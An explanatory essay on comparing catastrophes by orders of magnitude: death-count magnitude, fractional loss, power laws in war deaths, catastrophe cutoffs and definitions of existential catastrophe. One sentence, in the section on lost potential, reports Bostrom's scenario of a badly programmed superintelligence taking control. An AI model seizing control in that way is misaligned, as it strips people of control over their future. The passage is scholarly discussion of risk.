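# Measuring catastrophic risk in orders of magnitude, and what such measures leave out

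## What it means to measure a catastrophe in orders of magnitude

Catastrophes vary so much in size that people who study them often compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A murder kills one person, the largest wars have killed tens of millions, and human extinction today would kill about eight billion. An event that kills a million people is three orders of magnitude larger than one that kills a thousand. Researchers, funders and lawmakers all use such measures, but they don't all measure the same thing, and no official body has set a common scale. Some count deaths or dollars of damage, while others estimate the fraction of a population, or of the value of humanity's future, that an event destroys.

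Which of two catastrophes was larger can depend on whether we compare the number of dead or the share of the population that died. *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) combined 119 published regional estimates and put the population of the Americas in 1492 at 60.5 million. By 1600, after a century of epidemics, war and enslavement, about 6.1 million remained. Pruitt (2019) gives the number of dead as about 56 million, fewer than the 80 million who died in the Second World War according to the broadcaster PRI (2019). But the population of the Americas fell by 90%, or one order of magnitude, whereas the war killed about 3% of the world's population.

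### Logarithms

The base-10 logarithm of a number, written log10, is the exponent that turns 10 into that number. Since 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000, the logarithm of 1,000 is 3. The logarithm of 1 is 0, and that of 0.1 is −1. Numbers between powers of ten have fractional logarithms. For example, log10(2) is about 0.30 and log10(5) is about 0.70, so the logarithm of 50 million, or 5 × 10^7, is about 7.70.

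On a logarithmic scale, equal steps stand for equal ratios. A step of 1 multiplies the quantity by ten, and a step of 0.3 roughly doubles it. Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition, because log10(a × b) = log10(a) + log10(b).

A logarithmic scale compresses large differences, including those between rival estimates. Our World in Data's *The Spanish flu* (2020) reports published death tolls for the 1918 influenza pandemic ranging from 17.4 million to 100 million. The base-10 logarithms of these figures are 7.24 and 8.00, so the estimates differ by less than one order of magnitude. This helps a historian who wants to place the pandemic on a scale without settling the dispute, but it also reduces a difference of more than 80 million possible deaths to 0.76.

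### Two scales that are easy to confuse

Death-count magnitude is the base-10 logarithm of the number of people killed. One death has magnitude 0 and a million deaths have magnitude 6. The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson ranked deadly conflicts this way. His data set, which archivists released after his death as Richardson (1984), *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels, 1809-1949*, runs from magnitude 2.5, or about 300 deaths, to 7.5. The measure does not account for the size of the population that suffered the deaths.

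Order-of-magnitude loss is the base-10 logarithm of the amount of something before an event divided by the amount after it. If a fraction *f* is lost, (1 − *f*) of the original amount remains, so the loss is log10(1/(1 − *f*)), or −log10(1 − *f*). A 90% loss is therefore −log10(0.1) = 1 order of magnitude.

Water engineers use the same quantity to describe how well a treatment removes microbes. In Australia's drinking-water guidelines, NHMRC's *A3.12 Understanding log₁₀ reductions* equates a "1 log reduction" with the removal of 90% of organisms, 2 with 99% and 4 with 99.99%. For whole numbers, the log reduction is the number of nines in the percentage.

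The table applies both scales to a population of 8 billion, slightly below the 8.2 billion that the United Nations (2024) gives for 2024.

| Share killed | Deaths | Survivors | Death-count magnitude | Order-of-magnitude loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | 7.2 billion | 8.90 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 4 billion | 4 billion | 9.60 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 7.2 billion | 800 million | 9.86 | 1 |
| 99% | 7.92 billion | 80 million | 9.90 | 2 |
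| 99.99% | 7.9992 billion | 800,000 | 9.90 | 4 |
| 100% | 8 billion | 0 | 9.90 | infinity |

The magnitude of a death count is almost the same for near-extinction as for extinction. Going from 99% of people killed to 100% adds 80 million deaths, as many as in the Second World War, but raises the magnitude by only 0.004. The maximum possible magnitude also depends on the size of the population. Brian Hayes, in American Scientist's *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels* (2002), remarked that after a war of magnitude 9.8 nobody would be left to comment. That magnitude corresponds to about 6.3 billion deaths, and a war of the same magnitude today would leave well over a billion people alive.

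*Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (Hanson, 2007) notes that someone who cared only about the expected number of deaths would hardly mind whether a disaster killed 99% or 99.9% of humanity. Yet killing everyone would also prevent all future generations, which is a further harm. Order-of-magnitude loss separates the two disasters clearly because it depends on how many people remain. The first is a loss of 2 and the second a loss of 3. Losses from successive disasters also add up. If one disaster kills 90% of a population and another kills 90% of the survivors, 1% remain, and the two losses of 1 make a loss of 2. Death-count magnitudes do not add in this way. Two wars that each kill a million people have a combined magnitude of 6.3, not 12.

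For smaller events, death-count magnitude is the more useful measure. Out of 8 billion people, 8 million deaths are an order-of-magnitude loss of 0.0004 and 80 million deaths a loss of 0.004. Both would round to zero in the table, although their death-count magnitudes are 6.90 and 7.90. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) reports that no armed conflict of the past two thousand years has killed more than 19% of the world's population, so all of these conflicts fall below 0.1 on the scale of order-of-magnitude loss. The scale is therefore much better for comparing disasters that have not happened than for comparing past wars, which it barely distinguishes.

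The loss in the last row is infinite by convention. With no survivors, the ratio before/after divides by zero, and the ratio grows without limit as the number of survivors approaches zero. Extinction therefore ranks above every finite loss. But people come in whole numbers, and one survivor out of 8 billion is a loss of 9.90, so the entire jump to infinity happens at the last death. Biologically, the critical point would come earlier. Hanson assumed, as a reference point, that humanity needs about a hundred survivors living near one another, and that a smaller group would die out within a few generations. On that assumption, a loss greater than about 7.9 would lead to extinction.

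An infinite score can result from the choice of formula, so it doesn't prove that extinction is infinitely bad. Cirillo and Taleb use a transformation of the same kind for purely statistical reasons. Their formula replaces a death toll *Y* with *L* − *H* log((*H* − *Y*)/(*H* − *L*)), where *H* is the world population and *L* is the smallest toll they consider. The result is close to *Y* for ordinary wars but goes to infinity as *Y* approaches *H*. Because the transformed toll has no upper limit, they can apply standard methods for extreme events. They then convert the results back into deaths before they calculate an average.

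### What the arithmetic requires

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so an event that kills nobody has no death-count magnitude, however much harm it does in other ways. Economists have the same problem with people who earn nothing, and often add one to incomes before taking the logarithm. Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, showed that when a treatment moves some people from zero to a positive amount, a researcher using such a method can obtain an effect of any size by changing the unit of measurement.

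The same method fails for extinction. Suppose an analyst adds one to the population before and after the event to keep the loss finite. The extinction of 8 billion people then scores 9.90 if the population is counted in individuals, but log10(8,001/1), or 3.90, if it is counted in millions, a difference of six orders of magnitude for the same event.

Losses of value cannot always be measured in orders of magnitude, because value can be negative. If the future after a catastrophe contains more suffering than good, and so is worse than no future at all, its value is below zero and the logarithm is undefined.

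A ratio also needs a baseline. The loss of one order of magnitude in the Americas is measured against the population of the Americas. PRI puts the same deaths at 10% of humanity, a loss of only 0.05 orders of magnitude for the world. Both figures are correct. The baseline for the value of the future depends on how that value is defined. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) defines it as the amount that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly.

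Some scholars object to dividing deaths by population. Cirillo and Taleb rescale past wars to today's population so that others can compare results, but they side with the psychologist Robert Epstein, who asked why anyone should be content with a merely relative decline in violence. If the world's population doubles, a war can kill twice as many people and get the same score. Defenders of proportions can reply that an absolute count makes the past look peaceful because fewer people were alive to be killed. Taking the logarithm doesn't settle this, since the analyst must first choose between counts and shares.

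Poor data affect the two scales differently. Koch and colleagues compare their estimate with HYDE 3.1, a historical data set in which the population of the Americas fell from 41.2 million to 9.7 million. Using HYDE's figures instead of theirs lowers the order-of-magnitude loss from 1.00 to 0.63, but lowers the logarithm of the number of people lost only from 7.74 to 7.50. When few people survive, a modest error in the number of survivors changes the ratio a lot.

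Finally, the measurement depends on what is counted. "Population lost" and "deaths" are different quantities, because nearly everyone alive at the start of a century dies by its end, but the population shrinks only if births don't replace them. Dollars, years of life or the expected value of the future would each give another number for the same event.

### Severity and probability

Everything above concerns severity, which is how bad an event would be if it happened. Probability is how likely it is to happen. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* explains that the risk from a threat is its probability multiplied by its expected severity. The same chapter warns that some studies estimate the chance of extinction while others estimate the chance of a lesser disaster, such as the collapse of civilisation, so comparing their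 percentages means comparing different events.

Writers also use "orders of magnitude" for probabilities, which can cause confusion. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* argues that estimates of existential risk may remain uncertain by orders of magnitude even after much research, so a stated chance of 1 in 1,000 might really be 1 in 10,000. Similarly, *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks* proposes a six-colour scale for communicating the "magnitude" of such risks, but bases the colours mainly on the probability of human extinction within a hundred years.

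Hanson's chapter shows that estimates of a catastrophe's probability can differ by orders of magnitude even when its severity is fixed. In an analysis he called "very crude", Hanson extended the historical pattern of war deaths to disasters large enough to kill nearly everyone, using two different assumptions about who would survive. If people hardly differ in their ability to withstand a disaster, one that is strong enough kills them all, and the chance of such an event is roughly one in a thousand per year. If people differ a great deal, a few survive even very strong disasters. Hanson's formula for this case is 1/*D* = 1/*S* + 1/*T*, where *D* is the number killed, *T* the total population and *S* the toll that the historical pattern would predict if the population had no limit. The surviving share is then *T*/(*S* + *T*), so a disaster with *S* equal to 99 times the population leaves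 1% alive. Under this assumption, the yearly chance of ending with fewer than a hundred people is one in 500,000. The two estimates differ by 2.7 orders of magnitude, and historical data can't be used to choose between them because no recorded disaster has come close to that size.

Combining probabilities with magnitudes requires care because magnitudes are logarithms. Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of a billion deaths gives 100 million expected deaths, a magnitude of 8. Multiplying the probability by the magnitude instead gives 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, the magnitude of an event that kills about eight people. Averaging order-of-magnitude losses creates a different problem. Total extinction is an infinite loss on this scale, so any chance of it, whether one in ten or one in a trillion, makes the average infinite. To compare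 those two risks, an analyst has to average something else, such as deaths or the fraction of people lost.

### The terms in use and the main positions

Global catastrophic risk is the risk of very severe harm on a worldwide scale, but definitions differ on the minimum harm that counts. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites one proposed minimum of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of the deaths of 10% of the global population. At today's population, the two death tolls differ by nearly two orders of magnitude.

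An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship. The US Congress chose a narrower meaning in 2022. The law, which Pielke quotes in *Global Existential Risks*, limits "existential risk" to outcomes that would result in human extinction. Its definition of global catastrophic risk refers to significant harm to civilisation on a global scale and sets no numerical threshold. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) follow that definition in their assessment for the US government.

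Researchers disagree about which quantity to measure, and about whether one is enough. Some would count harms, chiefly deaths and economic damage, because people can observe them and compare them with past events. Others would measure the fraction of the future's value that a catastrophe destroys. This approach is similar in spirit to *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015), which defines existential catastrophe as the loss of a large fraction of expected value. By this measure, a dictatorship that kills few people can rank beside a disaster that kills billions. Still others would record several dimensions separately, such as the number of deaths, who dies and whether the survivors can recover, without combining them into a single total.

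## The case for counting deaths and damage by powers of ten

One advantage of counting harms is that people have recorded the death tolls of wars, famines and epidemics for centuries, so a researcher can compare a possible catastrophe with past ones without first predicting the long-term future. These tolls vary enormously in size and many are unreliable, but a logarithmic scale helps with both problems.

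### Richardson's catalogue of deadly quarrels

Lewis Fry Richardson, who devised the magnitude scale for conflicts described above, was a Quaker who drove ambulances in France during the First World War. He wanted to test theories about the causes of war against data, and from about 1940 until his death in 1953 he compiled a list of deadly conflicts since about 1820. Hayes writes in American Scientist that the list included murders, riots, civil wars and world wars, because Richardson thought that killings one group considered murder were often considered legitimate war by another. He left out accidents and natural disasters. He also left out wartime deaths from famine and disease because he saw no reliable way to separate their causes.

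Historians often gave Richardson conflicting figures. In *Lewis Fry Richardson* (2020), a book on his legacy, the editor Gleditsch recalls three estimates of deaths in the Union army during the American Civil War: 359,528, 279,376 and 166,623. The largest is more than twice the smallest. Richardson wrote them as base-10 logarithms, 5.6, 5.4 and 5.2, which in his view brought out "their substantial agreement".

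Hayes notes that researchers can usually estimate the logarithm of a death toll to within 0.5, even when they can't agree on the toll itself. A war of magnitude 6 may therefore have killed anywhere from about 316,000 to 3.16 million people. That range is very wide, but it is narrow enough to distinguish such a war from one of magnitude 4. If two wars differ by less than 1 on the scale, though, the one with the lower score may have been deadlier.

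Richardson's list contains 315 conflicts of magnitude 2.5 or more. Only the two World Wars reached magnitude 7, and together they killed about 36 million people, roughly 60% of the deaths he counted. Seven more conflicts reached magnitude 6, among them the Taiping Rebellion in China and the Spanish Civil War. At the other end of the scale, murders and other quarrels that killed one to three people caused 9.7 million deaths in total. All the conflicts in between, including more than 300 wars, accounted for less than a quarter of the deaths.

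He also found that the starting dates of wars fitted a Poisson distribution, the pattern that results when events happen independently and at a constant average rate. He saw no clear trend towards more or fewer wars, and only a slight hint that one war makes another more likely. He had less success identifying causes. For example, he believed that arms races lead to war, but he found one before only 13 of the 315 conflicts.

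### Why the largest wars cause most of the deaths

Richardson's best-known finding is that the frequency of wars falls with their size according to a power law. This means the frequency of wars with *x* deaths is proportional to *x*^−α, where α is a constant. A larger α makes big wars rarer.

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) estimates a power-law exponent of 1.53 for deaths in wars between states. Counting all wars of at least a given size, instead of exactly that size, lowers the exponent by 1, so the number of wars with at least *x* deaths is proportional to *x*^−0.53. Multiplying *x* by ten divides this number by 10^0.53, or about 3.4. So out of every 100 wars that kill at least 10,000 people, about 30 kill at least 100,000 and about 9 kill at least a million.

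With each step up the scale, wars become 3.4 times less frequent but each one kills ten times as many people, so total deaths rise about threefold. The table shows this for 100 wars, leaving out the small chance of a war with more than 100 million deaths.

| Deaths per war | Number of wars | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 70 | 2.2 million |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 21 | 6.5 million |
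| 1 million to 10 million | 6 | 19 million |
| 10 million to 100 million | 2 | 57 million |

The two largest wars cause about two-thirds of the deaths, which is close to the share Richardson found for the World Wars. Hayes concluded that anyone who wants to reduce deaths from war should above all prevent wars between great powers.

This result depends on the exponent. When α is exactly 2, a tenfold rise in deaths makes a war ten times rarer, and each order of magnitude contributes the same number of deaths. When α is greater than 2, small events cause most of the deaths, as seems to happen within individual wars. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) reports exponents of around 2.5 for the separate attacks and battles that make up a war, so a tenfold rise in deaths makes such an event about 32 times rarer. In its simulations of whole wars made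 up of such events, the death totals had exponents in the range others had found for real wars, about 1.5 to 1.7.

Power laws with low exponents also make averages misleading. Clauset points out that if Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now, 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone who measured a few hundred people would probably get the average badly wrong. Wars vary similarly in size. The median war between states since 1823 had 7,900 battle deaths, against 16.6 million in the Second World War, according to *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025). If an ordinary bar chart showed the Second World War as a bar one metre high, the median war's bar would be half a millimetre high, whereas a logarithmic chart would let readers see both.

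A long period without a huge war is weak evidence that the danger has passed. Michael Spagat and Stijn van Weezel, in a chapter of Gleditsch's book, start from a data set in which 2 of the 362 wars up to 1945 were at least as large as the First World War, a rate of about 0.6%. If each new war has that chance of growing so large, there is about a 30% chance that none of the next 200 will. People who lived through 200 wars without a huge one could easily conclude, wrongly, that huge wars no longer happen.

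### Later tests of Richardson's claims

Clauset tested both of Richardson's claims on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, using modern statistical methods. New wars began every 1.91 years on average, and their timing was consistent with a constant rate. Their sizes were consistent with a power law only for the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, and smaller wars fit less well. Large events dominate deaths from war but may not dominate deaths from violence in general, because Richardson's own figures suggest that no single law covers all violence. If the exponent of 1.53 held down to murder, quarrels with one to three deaths would contribute almost nothing to the total, but he found that they killed 9.7 million people.

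Other researchers have found similar exponents. *War size distribution* (González-Val 2015) adds civil and colonial wars to the wars between states. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) compares conflicts with natural disasters. The last column of the table gives the factor by which the frequency of events falls when the minimum death toll rises tenfold.

| Source | Events | Exponent α | Frequency divided by |
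|---|---|---|---|
| Clauset | Wars between states, 1823–2003 | 1.53 | 3.4 |
| González-Val | All wars involving a state, 1816–2007 | 1.74 | 5.5 |
| González-Val | The same wars, in deaths per thousand inhabitants of the warring countries | 1.90 | 7.9 |
| *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* | Armed conflicts, 1946–2008 | 1.54 | 3.5 |
| *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* | Earthquakes | 1.51 | 3.2 |
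| *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* | Storms | 1.65 | 4.5 |

All of these exponents are below 2, so the largest events dominate in every row, though much less when González-Val divides deaths by population. Comparing such studies requires knowing which exponent each one reports. *War Size Distribution* (González-Val 2014), an earlier version of the same work, gives 0.464 for wars between states. That exponent describes wars of at least a given size, so it corresponds to an α of 1.464.

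The main rival to the power law is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of war sizes follow a bell curve. Under a lognormal, each tenfold rise in deaths reduces the frequency by a larger factor than the one before, so extremely large wars are rarer than a power law implies. González-Val's 2014 version reported that the lognormal fitted very poorly. The 2015 version, which used more wars and a stricter method, found the power law plausible but could not reject the lognormal. González-Val also tested each year from 1989 to 2010 separately, and the power law failed in 8 of the 22. In *Pattern Analysis of World Conflicts over the past 600 years* (2018), a lognormal gave the best fit to deaths per year, although a power law could also describe the largest conflicts.

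Which curve is right makes little practical difference for wars of the sizes already seen, since a few large wars caused most of the deaths either way. The curves diverge for wars much larger than the Second World War, where there are no data. An estimate of how often to expect a war with a billion deaths therefore depends heavily on an untestable assumption about which curve is right.

Researchers also disagree about whether the risk has changed since 1945. Clauset counted ten large wars, with at least 26,625 battle deaths each, between 1914 and 1939, and five between 1940 and 2003. But when he simulated histories with a constant risk, 62% of them contained a stretch at least as peaceful as the one after 1940. He calculated that the peace would have to last about another hundred years to be statistically significant. If the risk is constant, the chance of another war as large as the Second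 World War is 43% per century.

Spagat and van Weezel reached a different conclusion after they divided deaths by world population, moved the possible turning point to 1950 and included civil wars. With all three adjustments, they could reject many versions of the hypothesis that nothing had changed. Clauset objects that dividing by world population assumes that doubling the population of Canada would make a war in Yemen more violent. Spagat and van Weezel reply that the division is appropriate for their question, which is how likely an average person is to die in war. Both positions seem reasonable, since the absolute size of wars could stay the same while the danger to each person falls.

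### From wars to all catastrophes

The same method works for other causes of death. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and divided each death toll by the world population at the time. He found 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity. Seventeen of them killed at least 1% in less than a decade: eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. Eleven of the 17 happened after 1500, which gives a rate of about 2% a year.

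Above the 1% level, the frequency of catastrophes was roughly inversely proportional to the share of people killed. Raising the threshold to 10% of humanity therefore lowers the rate to about 0.2% a year, or a 5% chance over 25 years. This is the borderline case in which each order of magnitude contributes equally to expected deaths. A 2% yearly chance of losing 1% of humanity and a 0.2% yearly chance of losing 10% both give an expected loss of 0.02% of humanity a year, or 1.6 million people at today's population. Events that killed about 0.1% happened at a rate of 8% a year, so they add less than half as much to the expected loss.

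These rates are rough. Steinhardt's lists show more catastrophes in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even for famines, which better farming should have made rarer. He suspects that historians missed many earlier events, which would mean the true rates were higher. But few catastrophes have occurred since about 1960. The figure for 10% is especially uncertain, because a rate of one event in 500 years leaves at most a handful of cases to check it against. A rate that is wrong by a factor of two or three can still distinguish a risk of one in 500 a year from a risk of one in 50,000.

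For some future harms, the power of ten may be all anyone can estimate. Parncutt (2019), in *The Human Cost of Anthropogenic Global Warming*, predicted that 2°C of warming would cause about 10^9, or a billion, premature deaths over one to two centuries, with a likely range of 3 × 10^8 to 3 × 10^9. In Richardson's terms, that is magnitude 9, give or take 0.5. Parncutt treats the range as one standard deviation on either side, which leaves roughly a one-in-three chance that the true number falls outside it. Dividing the 10^12 tonnes of carbon that would cause this warming by 10^9 deaths gives what he calls the "1,000-tonne rule" of one future death for every thousand tonnes burned.

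Parncutt began with a guess about the total number of deaths and compared it with evidence such as current deaths from poverty and hunger, rather than adding up separate causes. He cites a projection of about 250,000 additional deaths a year from climate change between 2030 and 2050. If that rate continued for two centuries, the total would be 50 million, or 1.3 orders of magnitude below his estimate. Parncutt considers such projections too low. His own figure, which he concedes is unreliable, allows for wars and ecological collapse. Claiming only a power of ten makes his estimate more modest, but critics can still dispute which power of ten is right.

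### Where researchers draw the line

Researchers who study global catastrophes also have to decide which events count. The minimum given earlier, 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, comes from an example of a clear global catastrophe in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković. They considered an event with 10,000 deaths or 10 billion dollars of damage, such as a major earthquake, too small to qualify. They set no precise cutoff within the three orders of magnitude between these examples, and saw no need for one.

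Both examples pair one death with a million dollars of damage. If we read this as an exchange rate, someone who valued a life at ten million dollars would have to raise the upper figure for damage to 100 trillion dollars. A logarithmic scale can show deaths or dollars, but it doesn't provide a rate for converting between them.

Others define the cutoff as a share of humanity. Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues used 10% in 2016, and Atkinson used 25% in 1999. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Components of Global Catastrophic Risks* mentions a 10% cutoff that includes people seriously harmed as well as those killed, but adds that a precise cutoff may not be possible or meaningful. The table compares these figures with one billion and five billion deaths, for a population of 8 billion.

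| Cutoff | Deaths | Share of humanity | Death-count magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million deaths | 10 million | 0.125% | 7.0 |
| 10% of humanity | 800 million | 10% | 8.9 |
| One billion deaths | 1 billion | 12.5% | 9.0 |
| 25% of humanity | 2 billion | 25% | 9.3 |
| Five billion deaths | 5 billion | 62.5% | 9.7 |

An explicit cutoff makes estimates comparable. By Steinhardt's figures, events that kill 0.1% of humanity, or 8 million people today, have a rate of about 8% a year, and events that kill 10% have one of 0.2%. Two forecasters who otherwise agreed could therefore give answers 40 times apart because one had the smaller kind of event in mind.

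A cutoff also lets people check forecasts. A series of questions on the forecasting site Metaculus defines a global catastrophe as a fall of at least 10% in the human population within five years or less. After the deadline, population figures can settle the question, whereas people could argue indefinitely about whether "civilisation was seriously damaged". Shared definitions are also essential when groups of forecasters disagree, because their forecasts can be compared only if they concern the same event. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament recruited 170 people, half of them experts on particular risks and half "superforecasters" with a good record on short-term questions. They made forecasts, discussed them in groups and then revised them, typically over dozens of hours. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) relies on the results as probably the best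 estimates of future biological catastrophes.

Any cutoff is partly arbitrary. The 10% threshold excludes a disaster that killed 9.9% of humanity but includes one that killed 10.1%, although the two death tolls differ by less than 0.01 orders of magnitude. The risk researcher Seth Baum has argued that it is uncertain how much harm would leave civilisation unable to recover, and lawmakers have chosen much lower thresholds for their own purposes. Researchers can reduce the problem by publishing the estimated death toll as well as whether the event qualifies, so that others can apply a different cutoff.

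### Whether the scale makes large death tolls seem small

Some psychologists think that people already care too little about additional deaths when the total is large. They call this "psychophysical numbing", by analogy with the way a candle is obvious in a dark room but barely noticeable in a bright one. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) describes earlier experiments in which the perceived size of a war grew in proportion to the number of deaths raised to the power of 0.32, so a war with ten times as many deaths would seem about twice as large.

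Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues then ran three experiments of their own. In the first, 54 students compared government programmes, including two that would each save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera. One served a camp of 11,000 people and the other a camp of 250,000. The students rated the programme for the smaller camp more favourably. When asked directly, 44% said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, and 42% had no preference.

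The second experiment asked 162 students about sending a water-purification plane that would keep about 1,500 people alive each day. They rated the benefit at 6.46 out of 8 and chose to send the plane 93% of the time for small camps, compared with 4.54 and 59% for large ones. These results exclude students who mistakenly thought the plane would save more lives in a small camp.

In the third experiment, 165 students decided how many lives a treatment had to save to deserve $10 million. About 65% set a higher number when the disease was more common. Their median answer was 9,000 for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000.

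Later evidence is mixed. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated the first two experiments with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. They confirmed the second experiment's result twice, but in all three attempts to repeat the first, people preferred to save lives in the larger camp, the opposite of the original result. Numbing therefore occurs in some settings, but seems to depend on how researchers present the choice.

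If people do respond this way, a logarithmic scale could make matters worse. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues give the example of reducing a death toll from 2,000 to 1,000, or from 99,000 to 98,000. Each change saves 1,000 lives, but the magnitude falls by 0.30 in the first case and by 0.004 in the second. The scale also compresses large numbers more than the subjects of the earlier war experiments did. Going from a thousand deaths to a million doubles the magnitude from 3 to 6, whereas on the subjects' curve the war would seem about nine times as large.

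Defenders of the scale can reply that people can use it to display numbers without treating it as a measure of how bad an event is. Seismologists also use a logarithmic scale, and they don't believe that a magnitude 8 earthquake is only a third worse than a magnitude 6 earthquake. Parncutt estimates deaths only to the nearest power of ten, but holds that every life has equal value, so a billion deaths are a thousand times worse than a million. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues defend the same principle with the phrase "a life is a life". On this view, an analyst should convert magnitudes back into deaths before comparing policies.

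This reply answers the logical objection, but readers may still react to a 7 as if it were slightly worse than a 6. The three original experiments did not show participants a logarithmic scale, so they can't tell us how strong that effect would be. They do suggest a remedy. When Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues told students how many lives each treatment would save and had them rank the treatments side by side, most chose the one that saved the most lives, and only about 16% ranked them by the proportion saved. Slovic's later essay *If I look at the mass I will never act* argues that large numbers fail to move people even when written out in full, and that societies need laws and institutions that don't depend on feeling. Those institutions would need the actual number of deaths as well as its logarithm.

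## The case for measuring the fraction of future value lost

A death count gives a low score to a catastrophe that kills few people but ruins life for everyone born afterwards. Some philosophers therefore prefer to measure a catastrophe by the share of humanity's future value it destroys. "Value" means whatever makes a future worth having, such as happiness, freedom or knowledge, so people with different moral views will score the same event differently.

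### From extinction to lost potential

The simplest definition of an existential catastrophe is human extinction, but Greaves points out that this needs refining. Humanity will eventually die out because the universe will become unable to support life, so only premature extinction can be a catastrophe. It also wouldn't necessarily be a tragedy if humans evolved into a new species, or if other beings with our intelligence and capacity for feeling replaced us. She arrives at "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

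Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe a case that any definition based only on extinction handles badly. A totalitarian regime takes over the world and uses mass surveillance to prevent rebellion. It rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up so much ash that nobody can grow food for decades, and everyone dies. Under such a definition, the existential catastrophe is the eruption. But the takeover does most of the harm, because after it humanity no longer has a good future to lose.

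In *Existential Risks*, Nick Bostrom (2002) had already defined an existential risk more broadly, as one that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He classed a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years as an "endurable" risk because, though it would be horrific, humanity could eventually recover. A repressive world government that nobody could ever remove might be existential.

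Bostrom's list also includes futures in which civilisation survives and becomes far more advanced. In a "shriek", as he calls it, a small group or a badly programmed superintelligence might take control and realise only a tiny part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", civilisation gradually evolves until the things we value have disappeared or exist only to a minuscule degree. He put no numbers on these losses, but describing an outcome as a tiny part of what was possible implies a fraction.

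Toby Ord later shortened the definition to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) lists three ways to lose it: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a dystopia in which civilisation continues "with little or no value". As *Are existential risks just about humanity?* explains, Ord's focus on humanity isn't meant to exclude the value of the environment or other animals.

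### From potential to expected value

Suppose there is a slight chance that people will one day escape from the totalitarian regime. Cotton-Barratt and Ord note that Bostrom's definition then gives no clear answer. If the takeover doesn't count as an existential catastrophe, the term leaves out the kind of event we should try to prevent. If it does count, we would have to withdraw the label if people escaped, because the loss would not have been permanent. They conclude that potential is a matter of degree, which is why their definition refers to expected value.

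Greaves reaches a similar position by asking what "potential" could mean. If it means the value of the best future still possible, the takeover destroys no potential, because a small chance of escape keeps that future possible. Even extinction might destroy none, since a random quantum fluctuation could in principle put humanity back together. Ord considered another reading, the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course. Greaves objects that a lasting dictatorship is a catastrophe largely because humanity probably won't follow that course. She thinks the most useful reading of "potential" is simply the expected value of the future.

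The definition could also use the value that an event actually destroys instead of the expected loss. Nobody could then be sure that a takeover was an existential catastrophe until they knew how long it had lasted. Helping a stranger across the road would also count as an existential catastrophe if it led, through a long chain of coincidences, to a permanent dictatorship a century later. Greaves finds this strange but not absurd, and accepts a definition based on actual value as a reasonable alternative.

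### Greaves's condition

Let *E* be the expected value of the future, *E*(C) its expected value if event C happens, and *E*(X) its expected value if humanity goes extinct immediately but painlessly. On Greaves's approach, C is an existential catastrophe if

*E* − *E*(C) > *α* × (*E* − *E*(X)).

The left side is the drop in expected value that C causes. The right side is the drop that extinction would cause, multiplied by a large fraction *α*. Greaves suggests 90% for *α* but also considers 50% reasonable. The choice is somewhat arbitrary, which she thinks is appropriate because the concept of an existential catastrophe is similarly vague. Her preferred definition also requires the loss to be permanent.

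Comparing two drops in value avoids the problem that value has no agreed zero point. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zero points, so it makes no sense to say that 20°C is "twice as hot" as 10°C. But adding the same amount to every value in the condition leaves the size of each drop unchanged.

We can therefore set the value of extinction to zero. The condition then becomes *E*(C) < (1 − *α*) × *E*, so less than 10% of the future's expected value remains if *α* is 90%, or less than half if *α* is 50%. Greaves doesn't use logarithms, but the formula for order-of-magnitude loss converts her thresholds into losses of more than 1 and 0.30 orders of magnitude. An event that leaves 20% of the future's value loses 0.70 orders of magnitude, so it meets the lower threshold but not the higher one.

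Unlike a yes-or-no label, a score also records how far an event is from the threshold. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* makes the related complaint that the standard vocabulary has turned early rules of thumb into fixed assumptions and discourages people from calculating expected value.

### Causing a loss and discovering one

To calculate *E*(C), an analyst needs probabilities. Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, which measure how strongly the available evidence supports each possible outcome. The analyst has to ask in advance what the future would be worth if the event happened. Comparing people's expectations before and after the event wouldn't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to expect anything.

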